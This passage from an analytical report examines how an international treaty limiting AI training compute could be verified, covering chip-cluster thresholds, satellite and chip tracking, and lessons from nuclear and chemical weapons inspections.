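| AI chip | A chip designed mainly for AI, or one that people can effectively repurpose for it | Design, factory output and sales | The precise definition, which an annex would settle |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory | The number and type of chips, and the cables between them | Whatever the annex on AI chips leaves unclear |
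| Technique whitelist | The only methods that developers may use above 10^22 operations | The training code | The list itself, which the technical body would keep |

Annexes would also specify which chip factories and chip-making machines need monitoring. Scher and colleagues call all their numbers best guesses that need further study.

The drafters would have preferred to limit models by ability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training. Its strict threshold is a little below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. The draft would therefore have banned new models on the scale of some that already existed. The drafters wanted a margin of safety, partly because developers keep getting better results from the same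 number of operations.

The lower limit for post-training deals with models people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many were freely available. A treaty could not recall the downloaded copies, but it could forbid large modifications to them. The definitions do not make clear whether several smaller runs on the same model are counted together, as they are under California's law. An inspector would need to know, because developers routinely train a model in stages.

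The draft handles number formats better than the American laws do. A party must count the operations in the format used or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, and a developer cannot halve its total by switching to a lower-precision format.

Anyone planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to report it beforehand through their government and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

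### Sixteen chips for five years

The draft ties these totals to hardware through the covered chip cluster, defined as a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. States would have 120 days to find every such cluster and bring it into a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own more than that by accident.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast cables connect them, or if they work on the same job. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third server in the same building puts them over it. The limit applies to memory as well as speed, so seventeen chips with an H100's memory but half its speed would also be a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues included memory to make it harder to spread a prohibited run over many small clusters.

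The largest unmonitored cluster can do only so much work. An H100 performs up to 989 × 10^12 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation 16 of them manage:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time needed to reach it:

| Threshold | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Post-training | 10^23 | 6 months |
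| Strict | 10^24 | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, so they get shorter times of 7.3 days for the monitored threshold and two years for the strict one. They conclude that someone with undeclared chips could reach the monitored threshold but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the strict one.

This calculation is right about training a new model from nothing, but it leaves out post-training. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 chips would reach the prohibited 10^23 operations in about ten weeks. The owner would be breaking the treaty on hardware that no inspector was monitoring. This seems a serious gap, given how much post-training can add to a model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, which would double all these times.

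The draft addresses the drift that weakens fixed thresholds in domestic law in two ways. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. This is much faster than waiting for California's legislature to act. To slow the drift itself, the draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. If that research continued in secret, though, the technical body would not know how far to lower the thresholds.

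### Recognising a chip and what it is doing

The definition of an AI chip depends on a few factories. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips use. Monitors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a declared facility. Today's AI chips are also fairly easy to recognise by their large, fast memory and the circuits that multiply grids of numbers.

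Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, and say they avoid relying on one by measuring a cluster's total capacity. This only partly solves the problem, because the definition of a covered cluster begins with "any set of AI chips". A party could still argue that its processors are not AI chips, and the annex would have to settle the dispute.

The draft mostly allows running models, so inspectors who found a cluster would need to know whether it was training a model or only running one. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference. An operator might connect 128 chips to one another with fast cables but give the group only a slow link to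 the outside. The group could then answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors can check cables much more easily than programs, but a new training method that needed less communication would defeat the test.

The draft's permissive rules on running models are harder to justify now than when they were written. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The Chinese company MiniMax has since reported that AI writes most of its new code. Scher and colleagues recognised that if AI could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspection. The treaty's definitions would then have to describe the kinds of work models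 are used for instead of amounts of computation.

### Proposed limits from 10^24 to 10^27

Other proposals use the same kind of limit but set it much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with three others from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

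| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires approval or a licence above | Limits on speed, in operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The November 2025 draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18, ban above 10^20 |

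The highest computation limit proposed for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, and the difference has little to do with what each proposal aims to prevent. Aguirre wants to close "the gates to AGI and superintelligence", a wider target than superintelligence alone, yet proposes one of the highest limits. Miotti and colleagues also want to prevent superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to give governments a "pause button" for large-scale AI development. Scher and colleagues want to stop superintelligence and, before that, any AGI that could automate AI research.

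The bans serve different purposes in these proposals. The November 2025 draft needs a low strict threshold because it is meant to stop progress at roughly the level of existing models. Both Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10^25 operations upwards, and the authority could presumably refuse one to a model that looked dangerous. They add a ban at 10^27 as an outer limit in case the licensing fails. Al Ramiah and colleagues set a single limit at 10^25, the figure at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

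The limits on speed add something that a total does not, because they determine how much warning other countries would get. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10^19 operations a second, a run of 10^27 would take just over three years. At Aguirre's maximum it would take under four months:

- 10^27 / 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years
- 10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

A ban at 10^27 operations looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the ban in the two more permissive proposals would not have applied to them, and their regulation would have depended entirely on the licensing authority's judgement. The November 2025 draft avoids this problem by setting low limits, but compliance with them is much harder to check.

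### What satellites and sales records can find

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the enforcement of any chip-based treaty into three problems. Monitors must prevent prohibited uses of the chips they already watch, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips. They think the first two remain manageable as the limits fall because, in the worst case, inspectors can switch off a known facility and governments can stop production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Finding undeclared chips becomes unmanageable first.

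Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The best clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. Smaller sites can use the same kinds of cooling as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

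The figure can still be compared with the proposed limits. At 40% utilisation, the training times are:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | How visible the site is from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Very difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | About the limit of reliable satellite detection |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Hard to distinguish from other commercial buildings |
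| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No distinctive outward sign |

A site just too small for satellites to detect reliably would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^27 operations, so satellites alone would provide considerable protection against violations of a treaty with that limit. The same site would reach 10^24 operations in three days, so a government that wants that stricter limit has to find much smaller sites by other means. Power records are of limited help because there are many small data centres and many other businesses use as much electricity as they do. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

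The other approach is to track the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI located the facilities that house about 3 million of them (15%) and identified the companies that own 15.7 million. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China without identifying the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

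These numbers support Scher and Thiergart's earlier recommendation to track chips rather than search for data centres. They recommend this because chips come from a narrow supply chain and because improvements in distributed training will let many data centres work together as one. Epoch AI's project identified owners for 78% of the chips but locations for only 15%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since the project looked only for large facilities and used only public sources. More than 12 million chips therefore have a known owner but no published location. A domestic regulator can ask the owner where they are, but a foreign verifier has to consider whether the owner and its government are telling the truth.

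A million missing chips would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. One state is unlikely to have them all, but it would be hard to convince a rival of that. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a determined state hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

The draft's deadline for finding small clusters looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect monitors to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of about 100 after a hundred days, and clusters of about 16 only in the second year. Yet the treaty text requires governments to find every covered cluster within 120 days. Many governments would miss that deadline without intending to cheat, and a verifier would have trouble distinguishing them from governments that were stalling. If small clusters had a longer deadline, missing it would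 be stronger evidence of stalling.

Finding hidden capacity is the hardest sub-problem. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, two of the four proposals, those by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measure for it.

### Methods designed for thousands of chips

Once monitors know where the chips are, they need to check what the owners do with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to do this. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper draws on 18 interviews with experts and looks for ways to evade each method.

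They conclude that states could eventually be confident of catching violations, but that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined government could probably get around the three technical methods. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods they reviewed to need years of development, and suggest that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

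Baker and colleagues are optimistic only about large projects, which they define as those using thousands of high-end chips for several months. They leave out smaller projects because checking them would intrude on ordinary computer owners and require more precise measurements. For example, randomly sampling a data centre's work can reveal a large violation but may not distinguish a small one from statistical noise.

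Taking "thousands" as 2,000 H100s and "several months" as 60 days gives a rough lower bound for this scale:

2,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

This is four times the total at which the November 2025 draft bans training and about 400 times the one at which it requires approval, so Baker and colleagues' findings do not show that anyone could verify the draft's limits. Two of their methods, security features inside chips and devices that read data passing between chips, might also work at a smaller scale. But these are among the least developed, and Baker and colleagues warn that making the chips secure enough could mean replacing millions of them.

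They accept that leaving out small projects has a drawback, since an advanced model might be dangerous even without large-scale use. They also doubt that any treaty could permanently prevent AI from gaining a given ability, because chips and methods keep improving. In their view, verification could instead monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A high threshold could be enough for a treaty with that more modest aim.

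### Programmes on other hardware

To explain why monitors concentrate on chips, Baker and colleagues compare the resources that AI development needs. AI chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space. Algorithms are also specialised, but an algorithm can fit on a memory stick. Generating electricity takes bulky equipment, but electricity has many other uses. Researchers fall somewhere in between. This makes chips the most convenient resource to monitor, although some routes to highly capable AI may not need many of them.

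Suppose an institute builds a capable system from brain-like hardware, as some of the Chinese groups that CSET follows are trying to do. The draft's definitions could miss it at several points:

- An AI chip must belong to the class of "advanced computer chips", which the draft limits to chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better. A brain-like chip from an older production line falls outside.
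- One of the draft's measures of capacity counts how many multiplications and additions a chip performs together. A chip that mostly sends pulses may do few of these, so it could score close to zero however capable it is.
- The training thresholds count operations. A method that learns from little data might never reach 10^22.
- A training run, by definition, adjusts the parameters of a neural network. Brain-like networks have parameters, but a program that reasons with explicit rules may have none.

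Like the Darwin Mouse, the hardware might also use too little electricity to attract attention. The institute would then have no chips to register and no training run to report.

The institute's work could still be illegal under the draft. The treaty forbids parties to develop superintelligence "by any means", and its research restrictions can extend to brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and older rule-based methods if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. But unauthorised developers are presumed to be aiming at superintelligence only if they break the training limits. An accuser would have to show that the institute's work "would materially advance" towards superintelligence, and experts could disagree about that for years.

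Scher and colleagues expect other approaches to AI to need far less computation than today's methods, and write that without research restrictions "the agreement would not be robust to their success". The other three works have narrower scopes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect monitors to set aside chips that are not AI chips. Baker and colleagues note that the equipment-based methods would fail if violators could use thousands of consumer devices. They hope that whistleblowers and interviews would still work because so many people would have to take part, but that reasoning does not apply to a laboratory with a dozen staff and one unusual computer.

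Starting with AI chips is still reasonable, since most of the effort and most of the known danger are there. A regime that covered every processor would have to monitor devices such as phones and washing machines. But it would be a mistake to report that a country has no dangerous AI programme when monitors have checked only its AI chips.

### Technique lists, interviews and whistleblowers

The whitelist is the draft's most original answer to unfamiliar techniques. Above 10^22 operations, developers may use only methods that the technical body has approved. Inspectors can therefore object to a new method without understanding it, because they only have to see that it is not on the list. Lawmakers usually try to describe what they want to forbid, and a new method can fall outside that description.

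The list applies only above 10^22 operations, so it could miss the most worrying new methods, those that achieve a great deal with little computation. Removing the threshold would close this gap, but inspectors would then have to review even the smallest projects, including computer-science students' coursework. The draft also leaves open how specific an entry would be. An entry for "reinforcement learning" would approve many inventions that nobody has thought of yet. If entries covered only exact programs, developers would need permission for every small improvement.

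For small efforts, the draft relies on monitoring researchers. Foreign officials could interview those who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on related ones, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An inspectorate could realistically follow a group of that size. By comparison, the major AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

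Almost all these counts come from companies and conferences in today's machine learning or chips. A neuroscientist simulating brain tissue, or an engineer working on robots that learn by handling objects, may not be on any of the lists. The inspectorate would need a separate list for each alternative route, compiled from publications and grants as CSET has done for China. Interviews should work quite well for programmes that operate openly, because the scientists are usually happy to explain their work. The interviewer's difficulty would be judging whether that work is restricted research.

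The draft offers whistleblowers unusually strong protection, including anonymous channels, asylum for them and their families, and the cancellation of any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and almost ready to use, but cannot tell how effective they would be, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. A project that needs hundreds of people is likely to include someone who objects, though this is less likely in a small team of volunteers. Large projects will also need fewer people as AI systems take over engineering work.

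Potential whistleblowers also need to be able to recognize a violation. An engineer who finds 5,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse can be sure of one, but a researcher whose brain-like network has begun to solve unfamiliar problems cannot. The draft restricts research by where it might lead, and colleagues may sincerely believe that this work will lead to better hearing aids. The technical body could help by publishing examples of reportable results for each alternative route. For instance, it could ask for reports of any system that learns a wide range of new tasks with far less computation than the best declared models, since people inside the laboratory can notice this whatever the machine is made of.

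A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. The host state would have 24 hours to let them in, and the draft allows up to 20 such visits a year in any one country. Twenty visits may be enough if good information narrows the search, but would be far too few to check thousands of ordinary-looking buildings.

The Executive Council must also approve each visit by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering or treat the refusal as evidence of a violation.

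## How nuclear and chemical inspectors defined what to look for

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have faced some of the problems that a treaty on AI chips would raise, including hidden sites and techniques that nobody expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear plants under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s. It missed a weapons programme in Iraq partly because of how its rules defined what inspectors had to check.

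### Significant quantities

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched when the share reaches 20%. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), the diplomats who negotiated the model inspection agreement thought the main obstacle to building a bomb was getting one of these materials, so they concentrated on tracking them.

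The agreement's objective was to detect in good time if a state diverted "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb:

- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

The amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are larger than the minimum that can explode. According to a passage quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025), the 25 kg and 75 kg figures appeared in the IAEA's first safeguards glossary in 1980. They are still in use.

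Inspectors use these amounts much as auditors use a cash limit. Suppose a plant had 40 kg of plutonium at the last inspection and has since received 10 kg and shipped 15 kg. It should now have 35 kg. If inspectors find only 27 kg, the missing 8 kg is a significant quantity.

This worked well for material that governments had declared. Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accounted for, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The IAEA had to ensure both but spent almost all its effort on correctness. It could request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but people came to see such requests as confrontational, and before 1991 the agency had never demanded one from an unwilling government.

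### What the rules left out in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), a former inspector, recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were working on several ways to enrich uranium. By 1991 the secret programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to two other inspectors, Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*.

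Its main method was electromagnetic isotope separation. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The United States used calutrons for its first atomic bombs but later abandoned them for a more economical process.

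American analysts had therefore dismissed calutrons as slow and inefficient and expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq was pursuing both. Calutrons suited Iraq because it had plenty of cheap electricity, and its engineers improved the old design with modern electronics. Thorne objects to calling the method "obsolete" because a government that wants a bomb may not care about cost.

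Rosenthal and colleagues describe several gaps in the rules that helped Iraq, most of which later reforms narrowed.

| Rule before 1991 | What inspectors did not see in Iraq | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards began only once uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment | More than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Iraq's own ore | States report on material from mines to waste |
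| Routine visits covered agreed points in declared facilities | Laboratories in other buildings at Tuwaitha | Inspectors can enter any building on a declared site |
| States had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Large plants under construction | States give earlier notice, under a change made in 1992 |
| Work without nuclear material did not count | Workshops making magnets, ion sources and centrifuge parts | States declare related research and some manufacturing |
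| Exporters did not report equipment | Imported centrifuge parts and power supplies | Exporting states report listed equipment |

Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material. But it did not have to declare much of the related work, so an inspector who heard about a magnet workshop would have had no violation to report.

The significant quantities would not have helped much either. Iraq declared that its calutron plant at Tarmiya had produced some 600 g of uranium enriched to an average of 4%:

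600 g × 0.04 = 24 g of uranium-235

That is about one three-thousandth of the 75 kg in a significant quantity. Iraq had also secretly separated about 6 g of plutonium, less than a thousandth of the 8 kg for plutonium. Yet Davis and Kay estimate that Tarmiya could have produced 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs, if all 70 planned separators had worked as designed, though they do not know whether Iraq would have managed this. Even so, the amount of finished material was a poor measure of how far the programme had got.

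The definitions were only partly to blame. Davis and Kay note that any research laboratory could buy the materials and machine tools for calutrons without facing export controls. Iraq also ordered the large iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. In 1990, governments intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme did not pass their evidence to the IAEA, which then had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

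### How inspectors found the calutrons

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War changed what inspectors were allowed to do. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors, in theory, unlimited access. The first team visited Tarmiya in May. Iraq said the site made transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it had needed far more electricity than transformer production would require.

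Then a defector described a huge electromagnetic separation project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and moving them, and veterans of the American wartime programme studied pictures of the buildings at Tarmiya. On 28 June inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp where the Iraqis had taken the discs. The guards refused to let them in, but some climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove round the camp and, while Iraqi security men shot at them, photographed the trucks and their cargo of magnets. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes in July.

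An odd power supply, a witness, large pieces of metal and the Iraqis' behaviour exposed Iraq's calutrons. None of these clues came from weighing nuclear material. Inspectors had the right to follow them up only because Iraq had lost a war, and an AI treaty between undefeated powers would not give its inspectors that right.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing agreements, such as using satellite images and taking environmental samples at places it already visited. Other improvements needed new legal authority, which the IAEA obtained through the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept.

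One new duty is to declare nuclear research even if it involves no nuclear material. The protocol lists seven areas, including enrichment, reactors and the reprocessing of used fuel, and excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". To help states apply this exclusion, the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggest asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application is related to developing a process in one of the listed areas. If both answers are yes, the state should declare the work. For example, a state should declare research that measures chemical reaction rates to design a reprocessing method, but not similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope.

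The guidelines illustrate this with an imaginary country, Ruritania, that declares a feasibility study on enriching uranium with commercial lasers. The study has barely begun, and nobody knows whether the method will work. The protocol still applies because its definition covers enrichment by any technique. The rules for private research are weaker. They cover fewer areas, and a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report the research.

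The equipment lists are narrower. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that negotiators kept them short to reduce the cost to industry. The manufacturing list includes items for many enrichment technologies, but neither it nor the export list includes dual-use items, which also have ordinary civilian uses. Iraq's rough iron castings might therefore have escaped notice again.

The protocol also lets inspectors visit and take samples at places outside declared sites when they have a question or find an inconsistency. They wipe a surface with a cloth and analyse the particles it picks up, which can reveal what people have been doing nearby. This had already worked in North Korea in 1992, when the government said it had separated plutonium only once but samples from its equipment pointed to several occasions.

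A government hiding a bomb programme will presumably not declare it, but the wider declarations are still useful because inspectors can compare them with purchases, satellite images and samples. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American analysis of the protocol, argues that this makes the early stages of a programme much harder to conceal. If inspectors now learn of a centrifuge workshop that a state did not declare, the omission is itself evidence of a violation.

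This works only where states accept the protocol. In March 2009, six non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, including Iran and Brazil, had more than one nuclear facility but had not adopted the protocol. By 2017 it was in force in 129 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

### Chemical weapons, defined by purpose

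Chemical weapons are harder to define, because thousands of useful chemicals are poisonous. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines them by purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes. It counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

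The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use. Tear gas, for example, is legal for policing but illegal as a method of warfare. Chlorine has many industrial uses, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon. Because the definition depends on use, it also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

Inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can check whether the quantity of a chemical fits its stated purpose. A few milligrams of a nerve agent might be for testing an antidote, but a tonne could not be. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that need special monitoring. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) (2019), which carries out the inspections, these lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical missing from the schedules therefore does not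 receive this special monitoring, but the convention still bans it as a weapon.

This distinction mattered after someone used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Novichoks were not on the schedules, but Chemistry World points out that the attack already violated the convention. Listing them gave the OPCW the right to monitor who held them and who acquired their ingredients.

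The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed their amendment on 16 October 2018, and Russia made a separate proposal. The OPCW's Executive Council took a decision on each, but CBW Events (2019) reports that Russia objected to one decision and Burundi to the other, so the matter went to the full conference of member states. Russia then suggested changes to its own proposal that made it possible to adopt both, and the conference did so by consensus on 27 November 2019. This was the first time states had updated the schedules. According to Costanzi Research, the change was to take effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

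That delay may be acceptable for nerve agents, since the ban already covered them. A compute threshold would become badly outdated in the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms improve sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the same model after 20 months with about a twentieth of the operations. The emergency procedure in the draft treaty on superintelligence would be much faster.

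### How far AI resembles uranium or nerve gas

AI researchers have adapted some of these ideas. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of AI chips and making sure there are no undeclared ones, much as the IAEA distinguishes the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. They also suggest that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a presumption seems necessary, since inspectors can rarely prove what is inside a building they cannot enter.

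Scher and Thiergart discuss "compute accounting", which is similar to accounting for uranium. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days and inspectors can account for 97% of their time. At 40% utilisation, the missing 3% is:

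21,600 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^22 operations

This is three times the amount above which the draft treaty requires approval, so small errors in the register would matter under strict limits. Missing uranium also still exists, so inspectors may find it later, whereas missing chip-hours are used up and may leave behind only a file that someone has already copied elsewhere.

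The most important difference is probably that AI leaves no physical trace. Any route to a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can detect either from particles on a cloth, even if they have never heard of the enrichment method. AI has no such common ingredient. Chips are the closest equivalent for today's models, but an alternative AI programme might use different hardware, and surface samples would not reveal it.

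Nuclear inspectors also know what the end product is. People agree on what uranium-235 is and why it is dangerous, even if they can argue about whether 25 kg is the right amount. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can prove that a model used fewer operations than a set limit, someone still has to work out whether the limit prevents the harm it was meant to prevent.

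Making bomb material is slow, too. Iraq began work on calutrons in 1982, and in 1991 it was still 18–30 months from having enough material for a bomb, according to Davis and Kay's article. Iraq was installing about one separator a month at Tarmiya. At that rate, filling the main hall would have taken almost six years. A large data centre also takes a long time to build, but once it is built, its owner can switch from permitted work to prohibited training without further construction. Ten thousand H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit in about three days, so a yearly declaration would be of little use.

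Chemical weapons are in some ways a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are, because the same substance can have good and bad uses and there are many ways to make a weapon. A purpose-based ban could likewise cover any kind of AI, with a separate list of the hardware and methods that inspectors check. But testing whether quantities are consistent with a permitted purpose would not work well for AI, because a laboratory needs only one copy of a model to design vaccines, and the same copy might help it design a pathogen.

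Inspecting AI would also reveal more secrets than inspecting nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium without learning how to build a bomb, but an inspector who obtains a model's parameters has the model itself. Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that keep models, data and code confidential.

The precedents are more encouraging on political cooperation and human sources. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe threat can lead even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly, and Scher and Thiergart note that better verification has helped bring about agreements before. Both papers find strong precedents for interviews and whistleblowers, and a defector helped expose Iraq's calutrons. However, Scher and Thiergart think the main difficulties with AI are ones that nuclear inspectors did not face, such as rapidly improving algorithms, training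 spread over many sites, and AI systems that might help a government cheat.

An AI agreement would also have to deal with work done before it existed. In 1993, two years after joining the treaty, South Africa told the IAEA that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. It let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, interview former staff and take samples. They had already investigated a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert that was hidden under a concrete pad used for repairing vehicles. A government that declared its past AI research could offer similar access to people and records, but it could not show that it had deleted every copy of a model.

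## Six AI programmes tested against the definitions, and what a shared definition must specify

Iraq's calutrons exposed gaps in the nuclear rules, but only after a war. Gaps in the definitions of AI are easier to find, because anyone can invent a few AI programmes and check which definitions cover them. The six programmes below have made-up numbers, but each resembles work that someone is already doing or could plausibly start.

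| Programme | What it does | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Large run | A company declares that it is training a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations, on 64,000 H100s for 90 days | A site drawing about 64 megawatts, and the company's own statements |
| Lean run | A company trains an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, on 16,000 H100s for 90 days, and keeps the total secret | A site drawing about 16 megawatts |
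| Post-training | A group downloads an open model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and adds 5 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning, on 160 H100s for 90 days | Perhaps a record of who bought or rented the chips |
| Spiking network | An institute builds a brain-like network on its own chips, from an old 40-nanometre production line. The network learns simple games from a few examples | Papers, grants and chip orders, but hardly any electricity use |
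| Robot fleet | A firm's 20,000 warehouse robots practise at night and pool what they learn over the internet | The robots, and data traffic that outsiders cannot read |
| Algorithm team | Twelve researchers with eight H100s look for a way to train models with a hundredth of the usual computation | Staff moves, and papers if the team publishes any |

The lean run resembles most of the Claude models of 2026, and the open model is about the size that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1. The algorithm team is realistic too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Such a team might become easier to notice later, because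 many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would need more chips to test them properly.

The next table applies each definition as if it covered the whole world, and ignores revenue tests.

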